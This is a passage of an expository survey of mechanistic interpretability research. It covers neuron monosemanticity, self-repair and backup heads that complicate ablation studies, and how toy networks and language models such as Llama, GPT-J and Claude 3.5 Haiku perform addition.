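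In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues studied a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They examined how it selects the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. Activation patching and other techniques from small-model research still worked, and the team used them to find a small set of heads and MLPs that directly affect the choice. Some of the heads picked out the correct letter. On ordinary questions, the team could compress the information these heads used into a much smaller space without losing performance, and that space seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as first or third.

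When random letters replaced the usual labels, A to D, an option's place in the list accounted for only part of what the heads did. The tools had transferred to a model far larger than those they were developed on, but the explanation they produced did not fully hold when the labels changed within that model. Testing only the standard format would not have revealed this problem.

### Are neurons already clean?

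In late 2026, several researchers disputed the claim that neurons in real models respond to several unrelated things. That claim is the basis for a common complaint about testbeds, which is that their neurons are too selective.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these figures preliminary, and the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. He argues that many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

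Cammarata also disputes the early evidence. The best-known examples of neurons with unrelated functions came from InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which almost no last-layer neurons were interpretable. When he retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If he is right, interpretability researchers drew a general conclusion about neural networks from faults in one early model, and that conclusion did not transfer to an improved version of the same model.

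*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron makes the name "John" more likely in both. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

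This weakens one criticism of testbeds. If neurons in language models mostly serve one purpose each, the mixed-purpose neurons that Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped to produce would have made their testbed less realistic. The new evidence also suggests that methods that operate on individual neurons deserve more attention.

But superposition can occur in the residual stream even if every neuron writes only one feature. In the earlier triangle example, three features share a two-dimensional space. If three neurons each write one of those features and nothing else, the directions they write still overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects well-trained models to look much like this, because the residual stream needs more compression than the neurons do, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, Tracr models could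 still be criticized as unrealistic because nothing in their residual stream overlaps.

Measurements of how many neurons a model uses also suggest that the residual stream is crowded. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

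The largest Gemma 3 model has a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. For a single token, it needs about 53 neurons per dimension, all of which write to the stream. Some of them may write the same concept or replace what earlier layers wrote, so this ratio doesn't prove that the model has 53 features per dimension. But it does make it unlikely that every neuron has a direction to itself.

Even if each neuron represented a single concept, it would still be hard to find where a model stores a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. InterpBench's small planted circuits don't pose this difficulty.

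The neuron evidence also doesn't prove that a model lacks superposition, and earlier findings of polysemantic neurons didn't prove that a model had it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists redundancy from noise in training and a rotation of the features relative to the neurons as other possible causes of polysemantic neurons. A rotated network can store two features in two neurons without any overlap between them, yet each neuron will respond to both features.

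Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3, so size alone doesn't seem to be an obstacle. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results hold for those companies' models, because their architectures aren't published.

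## Components that compensate when others are removed

Unlike massive activations, which are present with or without intervention, self-repair appears only when a researcher removes a component. Later components then change their behavior, so the output changes less than the removed component's own contribution would suggest. This is a direct problem for ablation, the test most circuit research depends on.

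### Name movers and their backups

Researchers first noticed the problem in GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to explain how it performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task that others later built into small networks. Given "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to", the model has to predict "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Some heads in the circuit detect that "Tom" is repeated, and others use that information to steer attention away from "Tom". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers also attend to "Anna" but lower its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

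On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. The difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to raise the right name's logit. They called the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the knockout "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, and the rest did other things, such as attending equally to both names.

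Backup heads are easy to miss when a circuit is judged by its behaviour. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checked whether the two still agreed. The smaller circuit failed easily because, unlike the whole model, it cannot compensate for the loss of its name movers. The 26-head circuit also failed when they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, with the gap reaching 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

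### Direct effect, total effect and the repaired share

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so could teach it to tolerate damage. *The Hydra Effect* showed that dropout isn't necessary, because a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it also compensated for removed components.

Measuring repair requires two versions of the same ablation. Let $\ell$ be the logit of the answer, $h$ the head's normal output, $h'$ its replacement, and $M(h)$ what the later components write when the head's output is $h$. Then

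$$\mathrm{DE} = \ell(h, M(h)) - \ell(h', M(h)), \qquad \mathrm{TE} = \ell(h, M(h)) - \ell(h', M(h')),$$

$$\text{repaired share} = \frac{\mathrm{DE} - \mathrm{TE}}{\mathrm{DE}}.$$

Researchers measure a head's direct effect (DE) by ablating it while holding later components at their normal outputs, and its total effect (TE) by ablating it and letting those components respond. If a head contributes 2.0 logits directly but ablating it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.6, later components have compensated for 1.4 logits, so the repaired share is 70% of the direct effect. This share is unstable when the direct effect is small. If a head contributes 0.05 logits directly and the answer's logit *rises* by 0.1 after ablation, the share is 300%.

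The Chinchilla experiment removed whole attention and MLP layers, one at a time, by replacing each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. It used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how far the answer's logit fell. The logit should normally fall at least as far when later layers can respond to the change as when they are held fixed, because later layers also lose an input they might need. On most prompts and layers, it fell less when they could respond. In the middle of the network, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

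Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by ablating single attention heads on ordinary training text, in models including Pythia-1B and Llama-7B. They found repair for many heads in the later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, so researchers can't correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a constant.

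### What produces the repair

Some of the repair involves no heads or neurons at all. Before the model computes its logits, a final normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the factor drops to $S'$ and everything that remains is scaled up. If no later component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

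$$\Delta\ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider this only a rough guide.

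Suppression is another source of compensation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the two negative name movers on general text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 Small predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted word and lowers that word's logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely. On the name task, removing the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads subtract less from the right name. This reduced suppression looks like repair, and the two heads account for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured on the task. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers stop copying it.

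Neurons in later MLP layers can also cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 2.0 logits and these neurons normally subtract 1.4, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.6. The 70% repair in the earlier example could therefore happen without any spare component. Rushing and Nanda found that in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. These cases were the tokens where the head mattered most. But different neurons were responsible on different prompts, and many others shifted slightly in opposite directions, so there is no reliable figure for the total share due to neurons. The 30% and the 39% can't be added because they come from different models and texts and have different denominators.

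Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nearly all of this is one phenomenon. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then turned the signal in these neurons down gradually instead of deleting it. The contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line,

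$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning that the component worked against the signal.

A component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is removed. An ordinary ablation would make it look like an inactive backup that had switched on, although its response to the signal never changed. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

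That leaves three heads unexplained. The 81 components were candidates chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Both figures may be right, because deleting a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while reversing a signal may not.

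Components commonly oppose each other in undisturbed models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The reversal is stronger when the earlier layer writes more, so ablating a layer should also reduce the next layer's opposition. The pattern develops during pretraining. It can't be the only cause of self-repair, because researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2, which doesn't show the pattern.

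### Why ablation works better on compiled models

Patching can test a component by breaking it in an intact run or by restoring it in an altered one. The two tests give the same result only if the component's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the model. The table shows this for two heads, A and B, whose combined output is 1 when both work and 0 when neither does.

| How A and B combine | Output with A alone | Output with B alone | Effect of breaking A | Effect of restoring A | Interaction |
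|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The interaction is the effect of breaking A minus the effect of restoring it, so it is negative for a redundant pair.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured this interaction in 129 compiled Tracr programs from the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them it was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable in its own subspace, so the effects of different components usually just add up. Strictly trained models are also partly protected, because their training penalises backups.

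By contrast, when the altered prompts contained three unrelated names, the two tests' rankings of attention heads had a correlation of only 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. Swapping the two names instead raised the correlation in GPT-2 Small to 0.92, so the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. A method that relies on breaking components can therefore work well on a compiled model and still score GPT-2's name movers as nearly irrelevant.

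Rushing and Nanda worry less about circuit finding than about exact measurements. A researcher checking only whether a head belongs in a circuit doesn't need its precise effect. If a head contributes 2.0 logits and other components make up for 70% of its removal, the measured effect is still 0.6, which would stand out among heads with effects of 0.05. This fails when the compensation is complete, which they note can happen on narrow tasks, and circuit researchers mostly study narrow tasks.

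### Remedies and their limits

Researchers can look for compensation by removing several components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and even the 26 heads in the proposed circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues could test only a sample, and they found the backups because they already suspected the name movers formed a group.

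In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this search by starting from a known set of primary components. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary set, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. With the three name movers as the primary set, this ranking identified the eight backups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The best score computed from the intact model alone reached 0.67. The area fell to about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

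The test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their influence after the same knockout. The labels and the ranking therefore rest on similar evidence. The method also needs a primary set to start from. If repair hid some of the name movers from the first search, the backups to those heads may remain hidden too. For eight models outside the GPT-2 family, there is no agreed list of backups, so Gong and colleagues could show only that adding their selected heads completed circuits better than adding random ones.

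Patching paths instead of whole components deals with repair more directly. Wang and colleagues changed a head's output only along the path to the final logits and kept the other heads at their normal values. This prevents later heads from compensating, but it measures only what travels along the chosen path. The heads that detect the repeated "Tom" act at an earlier position in the sentence, so they have no direct effect on the final logits. The team therefore had to work backwards from the output, patching paths into one group of heads at a time and interpreting each group before moving on.

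Freezing later components also changes what is measured. If later neurons always cancel 1.4 of a head's 2.0 logits, path patching with those neurons frozen may give 2.0, the amount the head writes, while ablation may give 0.6, the amount the model would lose without the head, so neither figure is simply the head's "true" importance.

Restoring components instead of breaking them reveals redundant ones, but misses those that work only with another component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads that detect repeated names score close to zero when restored. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also finds that tests which break components can't recover every part of a redundant group. Running both tests would find more components, but not all of them. If a behaviour needs head B together with either A or its backup A′, breaking A has no effect because A′ remains,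 and restoring A in an altered run has no effect because B is missing.

Rushing and Nanda suggest two other precautions that are easy to apply: freezing the normalisation factor and avoiding zero ablation, which tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream more than other ablations do. Both reduce the repair caused by rescaling but leave backup heads and suppression in place.

Some circuits may not need a remedy for compensation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after removing the circuit that handles whether something is alive, a search found no strong, compact backup in any of four models. The search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

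### Does repair grow with scale?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026), Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to cause a similar direct loss in each model, then measured the loss that reached the output. The repaired shares below are calculated from their averages over 2,000 prompts. For the last column, they held selected backup heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not respond to the removal.

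| Pythia model | Direct loss (logits) | Loss at the output | Repaired share | Loss with backups held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

Removing the retrieval heads made the three smallest models favour the right name slightly *more*, while the two largest recovered only about a third of what they lost. Much of this contrast comes from suppressing heads, which normally reduce the logit difference between the names. In the 410-million-parameter model they reduce it by 1.1 logits, about 25% of its final value. In the 12-billion-parameter model they reduce it by only 0.2, so there is much less suppression to lift when the retrieval heads are removed. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest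 that small models overshoot in their middle layers and need this correction, whereas large models form the answer more gradually.

Ablation understates importance less in the larger models on this task, which is encouraging. But preventing the backups from responding still increased the loss by about 0.30 logits at 12 billion parameters, and the response was spread over more heads. One head accounted for 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, while it took 34 in the largest. A complete circuit may therefore be harder to find in large models, even though they repair less overall.

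On another task, by contrast, the larger models seem to be better protected. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five main induction heads, which continue repeated text, destroyed less than 5% of the gain from repetition in GPT-2 Medium and Large, but up to 64% in other models. However, the remaining heads may have been doing the same job all along, which would be redundancy rather than a response to the removal.

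The roughly 70% repair in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model also doesn't fit a simple decline with size, but that experiment removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so its figure isn't comparable with the 32% for Pythia-6.9B. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of one name mover grew during fine-tuning on IOI. Repair seems to depend on the task, the removed component and the training as well as on size, and the Pythia comparison includes only models far smaller than frontier models.

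Evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, is even more limited. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) includes a small trial on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the outputs of five heads linked to reasoning with their averages lowered the model's score on competition mathematics from about 60 to about 50, and doing the same to five other heads had a similar effect. Compensation could explain the similarity, but so could poorly chosen averages, since these prompts vary widely in length and content. The trial did not measure direct effects, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

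## Addition in small networks and in language models

Addition is one of the few operations that researchers have traced in detail in both tiny networks and large language models, so they can directly check whether a mechanism found in a toy setting also occurs in a model trained on ordinary text. The tiny networks learned an algorithm from examples rather than having one planted in them, so the reference answer is the explanation that researchers later reconstructed from the weights.

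### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

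The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, it represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of $wa$, and does the same for $b$. It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Finally, it scores every possible answer $c$ by

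$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The remainder takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

The same calculation is easy to do by hand on a clock face, where numbers wrap around at 12 and each hour is 30°. To add 8 and 6, we start with their angles, 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −½ and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give a cosine of ½ and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the angle 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87. A second circle with steps of 150° separates them better. On that circle, the right answer again scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Over both circles, the right answer totals 2, its neighbours total 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers (0 and 4) total 1.

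With 113 numbers and only the slowest circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network used five faster circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

The evidence for this explanation is unusually complete. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed every other frequency from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts of the computation that the explanation leaves out mostly made the network's predictions worse. When they removed from the MLP's activations the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the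 loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

They also used the explanation to study grokking. The network memorised during the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric circuit then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. After that, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers and accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks didn't grok.

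### The Clock and the Pizza

Even small networks do not all use this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which the paper calls the Clock. The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on $a$ by quantities that depend on $b$, and attention makes this possible. When the researchers fixed the attention weights, the networks learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

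The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the sum determines which line. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies on the same line in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs have the same sum, because 16 is equivalent to 4 on a clock. The network therefore only has to identify which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

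In the Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock, the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, while the Clock's explained 75%. Without the Pizza's formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like reasonable support for the Clock, the wrong algorithm.

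The network switched sharply between the two algorithms as Zhong and colleagues varied its width and attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used no circle at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the networks share a single algorithm at a more abstract level, but notes that changing the training settings produces different circuits. An exact explanation of one small network may therefore be wrong for another that has learned the same task equally well.

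Ordinary addition involves carries rather than wrap-around, and small transformers can learn a clean procedure for it too. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, fully verified the algorithm of a small transformer that adds multi-digit numbers, including its rare edge cases. Like the modular networks, this transformer was trained for the task.

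### Heuristics and helices

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Two groups studied how this addition works in many of the same models and reached conclusions that sound incompatible.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6B). They concluded that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that individual neurons carry out. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is highly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a single operand, for instance when the first number is even, and often pass this information to later layers instead of raising the logits of an answer directly.

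A few rules together can identify the answer, though no single rule can. The range rule promotes all numbers from 150 to 180. If another neuron promotes results that end in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 get support from both. A third neuron that promotes results between 140 and 160 would give 158 the most support. The model adds up many such small contributions.

About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama3-8B were enough for it to do arithmetic well, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to a particular problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from other heuristics.

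The labels depend partly on judgement. The researchers defined the types themselves after looking at activation patterns, and they counted a neuron as a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. The account also only partly explains errors. Problems the model got wrong had *more* matching neurons on average than those it got right, though these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

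Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers. They fitted the activation for a number $a$ with

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where $C$ is a matrix that places these nine quantities in the model's activation space. The first quantity grows steadily with the number, and the others go round in circles, so together they trace a kind of helix. The period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the period of 10 tracks the last digit.

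They tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching the fitted values into a run on a different sum. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect of patching in the real activation, compared with 73% for the nine directions along which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

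Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which they suspect the MLPs perform using trigonometric identities. The Clock and the Pizza differ in that step, so finding a helix for the sum at the end doesn't show which of the two the model uses, if either. The helix for $a+b$ also explained less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

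### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of this work uses open models, but Anthropic's researchers have traced an addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. They first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. They then traced which features influenced which others on the prompt "36+59=".

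The circuit computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Another works out only the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. A fairly rough estimate is enough because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

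Interventions mostly support this picture. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path broke down, the size path stayed largely intact, and the model answered 98. The final 8 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

The last-digit feature is also active outside written sums, when the model predicts the year of a citation from the journal's volume number. The year is the volume number plus the year before the first volume, so volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 appeared in 36 + 1959 = 1995. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. This is good evidence for a reusable mechanism in a commercial model. However, the transcoder leaves part of the MLPs' output unexplained, and the analysis holds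 attention patterns fixed, so the circuit may be missing important parts.

### One mechanism described at different levels

Heuristics and helices are more compatible than they sound. The wave $\cos(2\pi(n-8)/10)$ equals 1 for every number that ends in 8 and at most 0.81 for all others, so a neuron that takes this wave as input and fires only above 0.9 implements the heuristic "the result ends in 8". Ranges are harder to produce, because a wave with period 100 that singles out 150 to 180 also singles out 50 to 80 and 250 to 280, unless the neuron combines it with something that tracks overall size. This matters little for Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose operands stop at 99, but more for Nikankin and colleagues, whose numbers go up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B.

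Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. The neurons are in layer 18, where they make up 0.2% of the MLP, and they form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One follows an odd-looking rule, responding when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Its output also points in a particular direction on the circle with period 5, and the outputs of the neurons in its group add up to point to the sum on that circle. Removing the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the answer to neighbouring numbers.

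These groups explain much, but not all, of the agreement between the accounts. Some important features in Haiku, such as one for answers that begin with 95, don't correspond to any simple combination of waves.

It is also hard to say which account explains the most, because the tests measure different things.

| Model | What the researchers kept or replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, modulo 113 | Kept only the five key frequencies in the logits | Loss fell by 70% |
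| GPT-J | Kept 1% of neurons, with inputs from the fitted waves | About 75% of the performance with those neurons' real inputs |
| Llama3-8B | Kept only the arithmetic circuit | 96% of the model's performance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kept only 28 neurons in one MLP, and all other layers | Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 86% |

The 96% looks best among the language models, but it shows only that the circuit contains the right components, not that "bag of heuristics" describes them correctly. The GPT-J test examines the explanation more directly, since it replaces the neurons' inputs with the formula's predictions. Even with their real inputs, those neurons completed only 80% of the prompts.

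The toy algorithm therefore transfers in part. Language models also represent numbers on circles and combine several periods to pinpoint an answer. But their periods are different because they reflect the decimal system, and nobody has shown that the models combine the two numbers in the same way.

Questions about months are a more demanding test, since "What month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12, and Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle. Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and only later converts this to February, instead of rotating around the circle as the toy networks would suggest. When they patched the intermediate result from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output numbers such as 14. Most of its errors on months occur when the answer passes the end of the year, where a rotation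 should be no harder. For months that the model got wrong, the patch still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model often fails at the conversion rather than the addition. Someone who knew the toy result would have recognised the parts of this mechanism but wrongly predicted how they fit together.

The expectation that a model uses one clean algorithm transfers less well. Five frequencies explain nearly all of the modulo-113 network's behavior, but in the language models researchers find hundreds or thousands of neurons involved in addition, parallel paths of varying precision, and features that no current formula describes.

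### Do stronger models use cleaner algorithms?

Perhaps the heuristics only reflect limited training. The modular network memorised before it generalised, so a larger or longer-trained language model might likewise replace its heuristics with an algorithm.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B between training step 23,000, when it could first do arithmetic well, and step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At every stage they checked, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so any competing mechanism probably contributed little. They also found that Llama3-70B depends on heuristic neurons in the same way. But Pythia-6.9B gets only 77% of two-digit sums right, so a change could still occur in models that train for longer.

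*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) gives the idea little support. It reports that small transformers learn the digits of a sum in the reverse of the order people calculate them. Neither increasing the networks' size from 10 million to 100 million parameters nor starting from the pretrained Pythia-1B changed this. Training on written intermediate steps changed how the networks learned but didn't fully solve the problem. All of these models are small by current standards.

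How a model splits up numbers may matter as much as its size. Nikankin and colleagues note that the models they studied store a number such as 226 as one token, which makes column-by-column addition difficult, and that models with one token per digit might work differently. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, as it added three ten-digit numbers. At each position, its activations contain the sum of the digits in that column and an estimate of the carry from the right.

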